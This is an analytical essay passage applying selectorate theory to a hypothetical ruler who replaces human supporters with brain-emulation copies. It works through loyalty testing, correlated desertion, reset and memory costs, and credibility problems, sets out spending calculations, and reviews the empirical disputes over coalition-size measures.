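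Loyalty tests would help the ruler choose whom to trust. In addition to the staged situations that Shulman describes, *The Age of Em* describes copies that agree to occasional simulations they can't tell apart from real life. A copy in an unusual situation would suspect a test, and Hanson expects this to make it especially loyal. If a real plotter approached the copy, for example, he would sound just like an examiner. But the same suspicion could cause trouble for the ruler during a real coup, because the general's copies might treat the attack as another exercise and fight to impress the examiners instead of to win.

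Testing matters most for able subordinates, whom dictators have good reason to fear. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model this problem in "Dictators and Their Viziers", which Gehlbach credits as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. A competent minister is better at judging which plots would succeed, which makes him more dangerous to the dictator. Weak dictators therefore tend to hire loyal but mediocre ministers. Generous pay only partly solves the problem, because a dictator can reward loyalty only if he survives. Sonin called this a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts.

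Copying could make the trade-off much less severe. A dictator normally learns how an able minister behaves in a crisis only when a crisis happens. With copies, he could stage a crisis first, see what the minister did when the regime looked doomed, and fill every post with copies of someone who passed. Able ministers would still carry some risk because they are also more likely to recognise a test. The ruler might therefore prefer less able copies who would be fooled, which would bring back a milder form of the original problem.

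A copy might also refuse an order on grounds of conscience. If an officer would not fire on a crowd, neither would his copies, at least at first. The ruler could detect many such scruples by testing, and then copy someone else. If he had nobody else, he could restart the officer from a saved version and give the order again with a different story, perhaps that the crowd was armed. No copy would remember the earlier refusals, so the ruler could repeat this until one agreed. The crowd would be safe only if the officer would refuse the order whatever story the ruler invented.

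The ruler might try to remove the scruple directly by changing the software. Shulman suggests that such changes could imitate the effects of drugs or neurosurgery, but he expects most experiments of this kind to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill. Unlike a human officer, a copy that refused could explain why to its colleagues only if the operators let the message through.

### When what persuades one persuades all

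Forty human commanders have different friendships, debts and grudges, so one may desert while the others stay loyal. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of deserting in a given year, independently of the others, and that a single desertion brings the ruler down, as in the original selectorate model. His chance of falling that year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. If he replaces them with forty copies of one commander, who all decide alike, that chance drops to 1 per cent.

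The comparison changes if the ruler can survive some desertions and falls only when at least half of the forty desert. With independent human commanders he is practically safe, because the chance of twenty deserting in the same year is negligible. With copies his risk is still 1 per cent, and if they desert, nobody is left to defend him. Because the copies' desertions are correlated, copying protects a ruler against a lone traitor but removes the protection of having many independent supporters.

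Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole even one copy of an emulation, millions of illicit copies might end up working as slaves. A challenger with one stolen copy of the general could try a thousand appeals on fresh copies of it, find one that worked, and send that appeal to every copy in the army at once. The challenger, as well as the ruler, could then use Shulman's loyalty tests.

The ruler could defend himself by copying several generals instead of one. He would be less exposed to any single argument, but if each general commanded enough force to bring him down, he would have to satisfy several clans. He could also tell his copies different things, so that they didn't all learn of the same broken promise, but that would make it harder for them to work together on anything else.

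Forty real copies of a commander would count as more than one supporter but fewer than forty independent ones. They might share a temperament but receive an offer on different days, while commanding different troops and having heard different news. An analyst would have to estimate how strongly their decisions were linked, and no data exist for such an estimate.

### Drift and the price of a reset

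Copies become less alike as their experiences differ. A copy of the general who has spent two years on a quiet border may feel bored and forgotten, while one in the capital has grown used to the president's company. As the copies diverge, the number of independent decisions rises from one towards the number of running copies.

The short runs that Shulman proposes would prevent this. He thinks they could also multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour, if each copy started from a state saved when the emulation was at its most productive. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes copies that last no more than a working day and estimates that they would cut costs by a factor of two or three. But these copies would lose the chance to learn from what they did.

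A copy that watches cameras loses little by being reset every night. But a provincial governor is useful largely because of what he has learned since he arrived, such as which contractor lies about the roads and which families won't work together. If he were reset every night, he would start each day without that knowledge. Written notes could restore some of it, but notes detailed enough to be useful might also tell him why he had been angry with the president.

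In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, Hanson argues that relying on short-lived copies of a single version would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that had adapted to different tasks might have no easy way to merge what they had learned into one mind, and the copy that was best on average might be worse at each task than the copy that specialized in it. Dearnaley is more hopeful and thinks that copies that had diverged for minutes, or even months, could effectively be merged. No one has an emulation to test this on. Even if Dearnaley is right, merging might spread resentments along with knowledge.

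Hanson also doubts that shared values would hold a large organisation together. He notes that values are usually well integrated within one brain, less so within a family or firm, and much less across a nation. When parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort. Even people who want the same thing can coordinate badly. He adds that evolution has already adapted human minds to loyal teamwork, so making them more loyal might weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

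These objections seem strong against a whole bureaucracy of like-minded copies, because much of administration is adapting to local circumstances, but they are weaker against a palace guard. Hanson allows that workers who were all copies of one intensely trained person would share values more easily and could coordinate a bit better. A few hundred copies doing the same job in the same city would be close to the case he describes, and a ruler who feared a coup might need only those few hundred to be reliable.

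The ruler would therefore let copies run longer in some posts than in others. He could reset the copies that watch cameras every day and count none of them as supporters. But the jobs that most need a long memory, such as high command, intelligence and governing a province, are also those in which a subordinate can do the most damage. If he let those copies run for years, he would eventually have to count each one as a separate supporter, much like the humans they replaced.

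### What a ruler could pay a copy

A copy might want more running time, faster hardware or a promise that nobody would delete it. It has no use for a villa, and Hanson expects emulations to enjoy spectacular virtual surroundings anyway. *The Age of Em* also describes retirement at a slow speed, which would be very cheap. A copy would presumably still care about the original's spouse or children.

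In Hanson's 1994 essay, a contract lawyer will agree to be copied if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, given its starting wealth and the wages it could earn. If wages are high enough, she may agree even though the copy starts out in debt for its own hardware. In his reply to Shulman, Hanson adds that copies can agree to the terms of their lives before they are created, including that their lives will end when they can no longer pay to live. A ruler who found an able person with modest wants could settle the pay of a thousand supporters by negotiating once with that person.

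The resources a ruler needs to reward those supporters depend partly on what he gives them. Running time works like the private goods in selectorate theory, because a year of retirement for each of a thousand copies takes a thousand copy-years of computing. A gift to the original's family works more like a public good, such as a road, because one copy's satisfaction takes nothing from another's. If the ruler gives the general's daughter a house worth $1 million, he has spent $1,000 per copy, but all thousand copies remember her as their daughter and can be equally glad that she has it.

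A ruler who rewards supporters with running time has to provide it to each running copy. A ruler who rewards them by helping their families can budget for each original person instead, because a benefit to a supporter's daughter rewards all of that supporter's copies. The ruler could also threaten all the copies at once by threatening the daughter.

### Promises to someone who can forget

All of these payments except the house are promises about the future, so they only work if a supporter believes them. The economist Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models why an autocrat has trouble making such promises believable. A leader needs captains to fight his rivals, and offers them a share of the revenue after victory. Once he has won, he doesn't need as many captains until the next challenger appears, so he is tempted to cheat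 some of them. If the captains expect this, they won't fight for him.

In Myerson's model, an absolute leader deals with each captain separately, so he loses only the support of those he cheats. Another kind of leader keeps a court, where a complaint from one captain turns all the others against him and he falls immediately. In the equilibrium of a numerical example, competing leaders with courts each have 30 captains and promise them 83 per cent of the revenue. After victory the leader would prefer to pay only about 23 of them, but the court prevents it. An absolute leader facing a rival with 30 captains can't credibly recruit anyone, so leaders gain by giving their supporters the means to depose them.

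A ruler with copies could cheat his supporters more freely than Myerson's absolute leader, who loses any captain he cheats. If the president breaks a promise to the general's copy, he can reset it to before he made the promise. The restarted copy will trust him, because he saved it when it still trusted him. Myerson points out that a leader who could replace any captain at no cost would have no reason to pay any of them, and replacing a copy from a stored file costs almost nothing.

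Someone considering a scan could foresee that his copies might wake with the trust he has in the president today, whatever the president had done since, so their trust would not be evidence of how the president had behaved. If the president needed volunteers, he might have to offer a guarantee. For instance, he could set up a council of long-running copies that kept its own records, held some of the access keys, and could stop the state's machines if he cheated any of the copies.

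Copies might make good members of such a court. Myerson argues that supporters need a shared sense of identity, so that they all react when one is mistreated, and copies would have this from the start. They would also find it easier to act together. In his model, a captain joins a leader only if he expects enough others to join, and a copy could often predict what the others would do by considering what it would do itself. Human courtiers might be less reliable allies for the copies, since cheating people whom courtiers consider alien may not hurt a leader's reputation at court.

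The council would count as an essential supporter, because it could bring the president down. He would accept it only while he needed someone's consent, and he would need many originals' consent only until they were scanned. If the original was dead, a prisoner or trusting, he could make the copies without offering any guarantee. But the copies might work badly once they guessed how he treated them. Myerson's captains are worth paying partly because a battle needs people who take the initiative, and a copy with nothing to gain from victory has little reason to do that.

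## Calculating what a smaller coalition does to spending

Selectorate theory uses two numbers, W and S, which an analyst gets by counting a ruler's essential supporters and the people who could replace them. With these, the analyst can estimate how the ruler will divide the state's money among the public, his supporters and himself. The illustrative calculation below is based on published models and can be done by hand. Its percentages depend on invented prices and tastes, so they can show which changes matter most but can't forecast any real country's budget.

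### Two rival offers

*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) describes a contest that repeats indefinitely, say once a year. The ruler names his W supporters and offers them a package of public and private goods. A challenger names a coalition of the same size, including at least one of the ruler's supporters, and makes a rival offer. If any of the ruler's supporters accepts it, the ruler falls and the challenger carries out his offer. The ruler wants above all to survive, and after that to have as much money left over as possible.

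Both can draw on the same revenue, R. Public goods cost p per unit however many people use them. Private goods cost 1 per unit for each supporter who receives them. A package of g public goods and z private goods therefore costs pg + Wz.

Suppose revenue is $1 billion a year and a unit of private goods is $1 million. A unit of public goods is a project, such as a hospital, that costs $200 million and pleases each supporter as much as $1 million of his own would. So p is 200, the value in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical example. As in their model, a supporter's satisfaction is √g + √z, so he needs four times as much of something to be twice as pleased with it. Their model also lets public goods raise revenue, which this calculation leaves out for now.

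The challenger has nothing to lose, so he offers to spend the whole treasury. He does best when the last dollar spent on each kind of good adds the same amount to his supporters' satisfaction. With square-root satisfaction, this means spending a share W/(W + p) of revenue on public goods. A challenger who needs 300 supporters would spend 300/500, or 60 per cent, on public goods. That pays for three projects and leaves $1.33 million for each supporter, whose satisfaction is √3 + √1.33, or about 2.89. A challenger who needs only three supporters would spend 1.5 per cent on public goods.

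### What keeps a supporter loyal

The ruler can survive without matching that 2.89, because the challenger can guarantee it for only one year. After that, a deserter has a W/S chance of keeping his place, while the ruler's present supporters are sure to keep theirs.

How much this matters to a supporter depends on his patience, δ, which is the weight he gives to next year's satisfaction compared with this year's. Here δ is 0.55, the value in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*. Someone who expects the same satisfaction every year values the whole future at 1/(1 − δ) times a single year, or about 2.2 years' worth. The supporter's choice then takes three steps to work out:

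1. If he stays, he gets the ruler's package every year, which is worth (√g + √z)/(1 − δ).
2. If he deserts, he gets the challenger's offer this year, worth V. From next year the challenger faces the same problem as the old ruler and pays the same package, but the deserter receives the private part only with probability W/S. Deserting is therefore worth V + δ/(1 − δ) × (√g + (W/S)√z).
3. He stays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. He would enjoy future public goods under either ruler, so they cancel out, which leaves the condition √g + A√z ≥ V, where A = (1 − δW/S)/(1 − δ).

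A represents the loyalty norm. If a deserter could be certain of a place under the challenger, W/S and A would both be 1, and the ruler would have no advantage. If a deserter has almost no chance of a place, A rises to about 2.2. The advantage applies only to private goods, because someone who changes sides can still use public goods such as roads.

The ruler looks for the cheapest package that meets this condition. This package costs him (W + p)/(W + A²p) of his revenue, and W/(W + A²p) of that spending goes on public goods. With 300 supporters and a selectorate of 10,000, A is 2.19. The ruler spends $95 million on public goods, gives each supporter $1.01 million and keeps $602 million.

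A supporter gets about 1.70 in satisfaction from this each year. Deserting would bring him 2.89 in the first year but an average of only 0.72 a year after that, because he would then have only a 3 per cent chance of receiving private goods. With later years weighted by his patience, both choices are worth 3.77, because the ruler pays him just enough to make staying as good as leaving.

These equations come from *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*. All the figures here are new calculations, because in the paper's printed example, government spending and the amount left for the ruler add up to more than the state's revenue.

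### From 3,000 supporters to three

The table shows the results of the formulas for four coalitions, each drawn from a selectorate of 10,000, with revenue of $1 billion. The last column gives public spending under a slightly different assumption about the ruler's promises.

| Coalition (W) | Ruler keeps | Private goods | Each supporter gets | Public goods | Public goods if he sets policy afresh each year |
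|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,000 | 13% | 16% | $54,000 | 71% | 84% |
| 300 | 60% | 30% | $1.0 million | 9.5% | 28% |
| 30 | 77% | 22% | $7.3 million | 0.67% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | $68 million | 0.06% | 0.3% |

A ruler who goes from 3,000 supporters to 30 cuts public goods from 71 per cent of revenue to less than 1 per cent. Each remaining supporter's pay rises more than a hundredfold, but total spending on private goods rises only from 16 to 22 per cent of revenue. The ruler keeps most of the money cut from public goods.

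The main reason is that pleasing 30 people with private goods costs much less than pleasing 3,000. The loyalty norm also gets stronger, because the coalition shrinks while the selectorate stays the same size. If the selectorate had shrunk in proportion, to 100 people, the ruler would keep 68 per cent of revenue instead of 77, and public goods would get 1.3 per cent. The stronger loyalty norm therefore affects the ruler's wealth more than it affects the public, who lose almost all spending on public goods in both cases.

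The main calculation assumes that the ruler commits himself to one lasting policy, which favours private goods because a promise of future private pay gives a supporter more to lose by deserting. The last column instead follows Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, whose ruler chooses each year's package while treating his later packages as settled. He then divides his spending between public and private goods in the same proportions as the challenger. With a small coalition, he spends several times as much on public goods as in the main calculation, though still only 3 per cent of revenue with 30 supporters. With the two smallest coalitions, he keeps nearly the same amount for himself as in the main calculation. A ruler whose supporters doubt his long-term promises is probably closer to the version in the last column.

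Going from 30 supporters to three barely changes what the ruler keeps. With a very small coalition, public goods hardly matter, and the ruler and challenger compete only through private payments. The challenger can offer each supporter R/W, which grows tenfold when the coalition shrinks to a tenth of its size. To match that offer, the ruler has to pay each supporter (R/W)/A² every year, for a total of R/A² however few supporters there are. If supporters are also easy to replace, A is close to 1/(1 − δ), so the ruler keeps about 1 − (1 − δ)² of revenue, which is 80 per cent when δ is 0.55.

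This limit depends heavily on patience. If supporters valued next year nine tenths as much as this year, the ruler would keep about 99 per cent, because losing a permanent salary would seem much worse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same effect in their 2002 model and conclude that patience is "not a virtue" in citizens who want good government. The limit also depends on the shape of the satisfaction curve. If a second million pleased supporters as much as the first, a single huge bribe would tempt them more, and at δ = 0.55 the ruler's share would level off at 55 per cent.

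A copy that expects the operators to delete it tonight, and does not regard tomorrow's copy as itself, has no future salary to lose. Its δ is zero, which makes A equal to 1. If such a copy could do anything useful for a challenger before its deletion, the ruler would have to match the challenger's whole offer to keep it loyal. Nightly resets would prevent copies from accumulating grudges, but they would also remove the main reason for a supporter to turn down a bribe. The ruler would have to make it impossible for a copy to desert within a single day, or choose originals who cared about their later copies.

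The four coalitions in the table are small or large only relative to the cost of public goods. Multiplying W, S and p by a thousand leaves every percentage unchanged. In a country of 10 million where p was 200,000, a ruler with 30,000 supporters would therefore behave like the ruler with 30 in the table. To apply the model to a real country, an analyst would have to estimate what public goods cost there relative to private rewards.

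Copying also helps a ruler most when he still needs thousands of people, and much less when he already depends on very few. Karsia's president went from 40 human supporters to 13, with a selectorate of 10 million. If p is 200, his share of revenue rises from 77 to 79 per cent. Public goods fall by two thirds, but only from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. With a higher p, his share would rise even less.

### Experts nobody can replace

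The supporters in the table are easy to replace, but some experts would not be. If a state ran on software that only five people understood, and any ruler needed three of them, W would be 3 and S would be 5, because the other 10,000 people in the country would no longer count as possible replacements. If only three people understood the software, W and S would both be 3.

| Three supporters drawn from | Ruler keeps | Each supporter gets | Public goods |
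|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 people | 80% | $68 million | 0.06% |
| Five experts | 55% | $151 million | 0.31% |
| The only three experts | 0% | $328 million | 1.5% |

Like Karsia's two drone programmers, the only three experts have no reason to fear that a new ruler would leave them out, so the current ruler has to match the challenger's offer of the entire treasury. The experts take almost all of it. Public goods get at most 1.5 per cent of revenue, so the rest of the country is barely better off than if the ruler kept the money. How replaceable the supporters are determines whether they or the ruler get the money that the public loses.

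This result assumes that the ruler falls if one expert deserts. In the 2002 version of the model, the challenger must also assemble a full coalition, which here would take all three experts. The ruler can then survive by keeping one of them loyal, which leaves him about 90 per cent of revenue. The two versions give the same results for the five experts and for every row of the first table, because in those cases the challenger can find the rest of his coalition among people the ruler isn't paying.

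Which version applies depends on what happens immediately after an expert walks out. If the drones stop flying and the government collapses, each expert can demand a great deal, even if nobody else could govern either. If the ruler can stay in power until a rival has gathered a complete team, one loyal expert is enough to protect him.

A real coalition would probably include both replaceable and irreplaceable supporters. Suppose Karsia's president depends on his 13 humans, whom he could replace in time, and on the two programmers whose copies maintain the drones, whom no ruler could replace. If he can pay supporters different amounts and the challenger offers everyone the same, he has to give each programmer almost 7 per cent of revenue and each of the others about 1.4 per cent. His own share falls from 79 per cent to 68. Adding two replaceable supporters would have cost him almost nothing.

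Copies that cannot desert need no pay. A ruler with fixed revenue who depended only on such copies could keep all of it and spend nothing on the public. Cutting a coalition from 30 replaceable people to one would save the ruler only about 2 per cent of revenue, but removing the last one would save another 20 per cent, because a challenger would have nobody left to bribe. A ruler who had already copied most of his staff would therefore have a strong reason to replace the few remaining humans, such as the operators of his machines.

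The human supporters might expect to be dropped. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* deals with supporters who think the ruler is as likely to drop them as a challenger would be, for instance because he often purges his circle. The loyalty norm then disappears, and the ruler must offer as much as the challenger. In the example with 30 supporters, the ruler's share of revenue falls from 77 per cent to nothing, each supporter's pay rises from $7.3 million to $29 million, and spending on public goods rises to 13 per cent of revenue.

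The same would happen if the 30 expected both the ruler and the challenger to replace them with copies next year. If they expected it only of the ruler, he could lose power before he replaced them. Even the whole treasury would not be enough to keep their support, because the challenger could offer as much now and some chance of staying in the coalition.

The ruler's best protection would be secrecy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that a leader who wants a smaller coalition has to surprise its members with the change. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who took over Iraq's presidency on 16 July 1979 and called the country's leading figures to a meeting six days later. He announced a plot, probably invented, and read out the names of 68 supposed conspirators. Guards led them from the room, and those who remained cheered. A ruler who could copy people could scan his chosen experts and test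 the copies for months before announcing anything, although the operators would have to know.

### A state a hundred times richer

Copying might also make the state much richer. An economy normally runs into diminishing returns when it adds machines faster than workers. In *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), Hanson explains that an economy of emulations would avoid this because it could add workers as fast as factories could build computers. In *The Age of Em*, he suggests that such an economy might double every few weeks. Even a small share of such a huge revenue could be worth a lot to the public.

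Suppose a ruler with 3,000 supporters and revenue of $1 billion starts copying his key supporters. His coalition falls to 30 and his revenue rises to $100 billion. The percentages in the first table do not depend on revenue, so public goods get 0.67 per cent of the new total, or $671 million, compared with $706 million before. The public is slightly worse off despite the hundredfold increase in revenue, while the ruler's own income rises from $132 million to $77 billion.

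This near-tie depends on the assumption that the ruler commits to a lasting policy. If he sets policy each year instead, spending on public goods rises from about $840 million to $3.1 billion, and the public gains considerably. With only three supporters, the public loses under either assumption. Spending on public goods is $62 million with a lasting policy and about $300 million with a yearly one. Enough growth can make up for a smaller coalition, but the amount required rises steeply as the coalition shrinks. With a lasting policy, revenue would have to grow about 105-fold to offset the fall to 30 supporters, and more than 1,100-fold to offset the fall to three.

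If the economy doubled every three weeks, even 1,100-fold growth would take only about seven months. So on Hanson's forecast, the public might soon have more hospitals than before, even under an extremely narrow government. But he also expects competition from copies to push wages down to what it costs to run an emulation. The model leaves out wages, so it would show a gain for a family that had a better hospital nearby but no longer earned enough to live on.

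### Revenue that depends on the population

Assuming fixed revenue makes sense for a ruler who lives on oil, but most governments tax people's work, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add a second source of income. People who are healthier, better informed and freer to move produce more, so public goods increase what the ruler can tax. Total revenue becomes R + Nr√g, where N is the number of taxpayers, r is the tax rate and R is now only the income that doesn't depend on the population. In their example, N is 10,000, r is 0.5 and R is 1,000, in arbitrary units.

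Now even a ruler with no supporters to satisfy spends money on the public. The first schools and clinics raise tax revenue by far more than they cost, and each further one raises it by less. He stops when another unit of spending would bring in only one more unit of tax, which happens at a total of (Nr)²/4p, or 31,250 in this example. Taxes then bring in 62,500, so after this spending he has 32,250 left, including his other income.

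A ruler with supporters makes the same investment, and he and the challenger then compete over the remaining 32,250. The calculation is the same as with fixed revenue, so he keeps 13 per cent of that amount with 3,000 supporters and 80 per cent with three. Some of the rest pays for public goods beyond the level that would maximise his income, and this extra spending grows with the size of the coalition.

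The next table compares public spending in two situations. In the middle column, nearly all the revenue comes from taxing the population. In the last column, copies do the work instead and bring in the same total, but public goods no longer affect that amount.

| Coalition (W) | Public spending when revenue depends on the population | Public spending when copies bring in the same revenue |
|---:|---:|---:|
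| 3,000 | 107,300 | 82,400 |
| 300 | 53,900 | 7,900 |
| 30 | 36,700 | 460 |
| 3 | 32,900 | 40 |
| None | 31,250 | 0 |

If the state depends on the population's taxes, going from 3,000 supporters to three cuts public spending by 69 per cent. That is a severe loss, but smaller than the 99.9 per cent cut that the same change caused with fixed revenue. If copies do all the work but the ruler still needs 3,000 supporters, public spending falls by only 23 per cent. Either a large coalition or a population whose taxes fund the state preserves a good deal of public spending, which collapses when the ruler has neither.

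Copying could remove both, though probably at different times. A ruler could replace his generals and governors with fairly few copies, but he would still need healthy taxpayers to pay for the machines. The taxpayers would stop being worth the investment only much later, when copies were cheap enough to do most of the country's work. In the model, public spending under a ruler with three supporters would drop to about a third of its former level in the first stage and to almost nothing in the second.

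The model treats all public goods as alike, which makes the first stage look better than it might be. A ruler spending only to increase revenue could choose goods that increase it, such as vaccines, technical schools and a road to the port, and might see no reason to pay for pensions or for courts that could rule against him. People too old or ill to work would lose their protection long before anyone copied the workers.

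The second stage might also be incomplete. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can eventually do all the work that growth depends on. Before that point, production requires both people and machines, so the supply of human skill limits output. Afterwards, people's output is added to that of the computers. Labour's share of national income tends towards zero as computing grows, but people still earn the value of the computing needed to replace them. Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than before.

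In that economy a ruler could still make money from public goods. The formula (Nr)²/4p does not include R, so income from copies gives him no reason to cut an investment that pays for itself. If copies raised R from 1,000 to a million, a ruler without supporters would still spend 31,250 on the population, though this would fall from 49 per cent of his revenue to about 3 per cent.

If wages fell as far as Hanson expects, the ruler's investment in public goods would fall by a larger proportion than what people can contribute, because the formula squares Nr. If each level of public goods brought in a tenth as much tax as before, he would spend a hundredth as much on them, or about 310 units. Whether copies only outnumber human workers or also drive down their wages could therefore matter more to the public than how rich the copies make the state.

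*Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a similar conclusion about AI without a formal model. It attributes universal schooling and wide political participation partly to the state's need for its citizens, and compares a state that no longer needs their taxes to one funded by oil. The selectorate model adds that the harm from this should depend on the size of the coalition. A ruler who must please 3,000 people still funds most public goods out of the copies' earnings, because that remains a cheap way to please so many.

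The calculations so far assume that only a rival backed by insiders can remove the ruler. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also let the population rebel. They count freedom of assembly and a free press among the public goods, since these help rebels organise. In their example, with 10,000 residents and slightly less patient supporters, a ruler faces a serious threat of revolution if his coalition has between 39 and 662 members. Below 39, people have good reason to rebel but so little freedom to organise that an uprising would probably fail.

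Income that does not depend on the population makes rebellion more attractive, because the rebels have more to win. It extends the risk of rebellion to rulers with smaller coalitions. In the model, these rulers usually do best by restricting assembly and the press even further. Such restrictions normally reduce a ruler's tax revenue because they make the economy less productive. If copies produced the revenue, he could restrict both without losing any.

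## Checking the prediction against data on real governments

The selectorate model predicts that a ruler whose coalition falls from 3,000 people to 30 will stop nearly all public spending, but that prediction relies on invented prices and tastes. Political scientists have tested the theory on data from thousands of country-years (one country in one year). Although no government in the data copied its supporters, the tests can still show whether coalition size has mattered among human supporters, and roughly how much.

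### Measuring a coalition nobody has counted

Rulers don't publish lists of their essential supporters, so researchers have to estimate coalition size indirectly. For the 2003 book, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues relied mainly on Polity, a dataset that scores how countries choose and constrain their rulers. A government earned one point for each of four features: civilian rule, some competition for the top post, a top post open to people outside a ruling family, and competition between organised political groups. Dividing the points by four gives W, which can take only five values from 0 to 1. S can take only three values, depending on whether the country has a legislature and how its members get their seats. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) quotes the 2003 book's description of these measures as "crude and primitive".

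None of this involves counting supporters, so if Karsia's president cut his human coalition from 40 people to 13 but kept the country's rules on parties and succession the same, his score would not change.

A newer measure, from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022), makes finer distinctions. It averages four ratings from V-Dem, a project that asks country experts to rate political institutions. The ratings cover how independent the election authority is, how independent opposition parties are, how hard it is to form and run a party, and whether a family, an army or a single party controls the succession. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the indicator against eight common measures of regime type on 30 measures of government policy. It generally fitted the data better, including among non-democracies alone.

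The new indicator takes thousands of values, but it still measures how open a coalition is rather than how many people are in it. Its scale runs from 0, for the most closed government on record, to 1, for the most open. Even the most closed government had supporters, so a score of 0 does not mean that the ruler needed nobody.

*Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, by Bormann, Hug and a co-author, instead estimates the two groups from population figures. It counts every ethnic group free of political discrimination as part of the selectorate, and every group represented in power as part of the coalition. This gives actual percentages of the population, but a dictator who relied on three generals from the largest ethnic group would appear to have a very broad coalition.

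All three approaches assume that something visible, such as party rules or the ethnic make-up of a government, reflects how many people the ruler needs. Copying could break that connection, because a ruler could replace his key supporters with copies while every visible institution stayed in place.

### What the 2003 book found

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with W when other measured factors stay the same. They used 2,373 country-years of data for government expenditure and 3,942 for saving.

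The results fitted the theory almost everywhere. Moving from the smallest coalitions to the largest was associated with a 20 to 40 per cent fall in the illiteracy rate and nearly 13.5 extra years of life expectancy. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, note that the book also linked larger coalitions to more spending on education and health care, more childhood immunisation, better access to clean water and faster economic growth. (This is the political scientist Jonathan Hanson, not the economist Robin Hanson who writes about emulations.) For private goods, the book reported the predicted pattern in corruption, black markets and construction.

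Total government expenditure differed by only about 2.3 percentage points of GDP between the smallest coalitions and the largest. In the illustrative model with fixed revenue, a ruler with 3,000 supporters spends 87 per cent of what he collects, while a ruler with three spends 20 per cent. The model's results aren't directly comparable with the data, partly because an official budget can record stolen money as spending. Crude measures also tend to make real effects look smaller. Even so, the mismatch is a reason not to take the model's percentages literally.

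The book also concluded that leaders last longest with a small coalition and a large selectorate. According to a review from the Independent Institute, autocrats stay in office roughly twice as long as democratic leaders. That comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from coalition size, since democratic leaders also face regular elections and often term limits.

### Coalition size or democracy?

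Countries with large coalitions are usually democracies and are usually richer. On the book's measures, the correlation between coalition size (W) and democracy is about 0.8, where 1 means they always rise and fall together. To show that coalition size itself matters, a researcher has to separate it from everything else that comes with democracy.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues tried to do this by residualization. They first used W and S to predict each country's democracy score, then put only the unpredicted remainder of the score into the main regression. Clarke and Stone showed that this method attributes everything W and democracy have in common to W, so the estimate for W is the same as if democracy had been left out of the analysis.

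National saving shows how large the error could be. The book's estimate was that saving rose by 12.64 points between the smallest coalitions and the largest. The book had treated income in the same way as democracy, so there are two errors to remove:

1. Democracies saved less, other things being equal. Leaving this out lowered the estimate for W by 7.82.
2. Richer countries saved more, and large coalitions tend to go with wealth. Leaving this out raised the estimate by 23.04.
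3. The net error is 15.22, and 12.64 − 15.22 = −2.58, which is too close to zero to count as an effect in either direction.

Correction changed the estimate for government expenditure from 2.3 points of GDP to −4.5, so larger coalitions went with lower spending. Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 results this way. In 28 of them the effect of coalition size was no longer statistically significant, and in another five it was significant but had changed direction. By their estimate, the book's figure for illiteracy was about three times too large and its figure for life expectancy more than four times too large. That would leave a reduction in illiteracy of roughly 7 to 13 per cent and, at most, a little over three extra years of life. The findings on economic growth and political freedoms, which the book had presented as among its most important, were no longer supported. A few other effects,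 such as those on trade and the number of doctors, had been underestimated and became stronger.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues used residualization because they thought democracy was partly a result of coalition size, so controlling for it could hide some of coalition size's effect. Clarke and Stone answered that residualization doesn't solve this problem, and that an ordinary regression is the right tool unless the unexplained parts of the two relationships are correlated.

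The stricter test is more relevant to a ruler who copies his supporters, because he could shrink his coalition without abolishing elections or banning parties, at least at first. His behavior would then depend on the effect of coalition size when other features of the government stay the same. Clarke and Stone found that effect to be weak or absent in many of the tests.

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, published in the same issue of the journal, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) defended their theory. They accepted the criticism of residualization but rejected the conclusion that coalition size doesn't predict public and private goods. They ran new tests without residualization, controlling for the elements of democracy other than coalition size, and reported that the results supported the theory.

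Better controls can't fix a poor measure, though. Later critics cite Kennedy's *Survival and Accountability* (2009), which examined the theory's empirical support, on the difficulty of measuring W and S at all. Gallagher and Hanson remained sceptical after the reply because of this difficulty. They also cite separate work by Jonathan Hanson, who found only weak and inconsistent evidence that W affects public goods in ways that ordinary measures of political rights and competition don't already capture.

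In the model, a small W makes private goods a cheap way to buy support, while a small W/S strengthens the loyalty norm. In the 2003 book's data, W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99, so a regression can't separate the two effects. These tests therefore don't separately support the large difference the model predicts between experts drawn from thousands of candidates and experts nobody can replace.

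### Why some autocracies build schools

Most rulers likely to staff a state with copies would already have a narrow coalition, so comparing North Korea with other autocracies is more useful than comparing it with Sweden. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher 2012) compares autocracies in East Asia. North Korea fits the theory well. A small circle of the ruler's relatives, party officials and officers has kept its privileges while much of the population has gone hungry. But South Korea after 1961 and Taiwan after 1949 also had narrow ruling groups for decades, and both grew rich quickly and improved public welfare.

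China and Vietnam are harder still for the theory to explain. China changed its policies in 1978 and Vietnam in 1986, and both then grew rapidly and greatly reduced poverty. Hanson and Gallagher find no evidence that the 2003 measures of W or S changed along with policy. In their view, the coalition's members and their preferences changed instead. The selectorate model can't account for this, because it assumes that all potential supporters want the same mix of goods.

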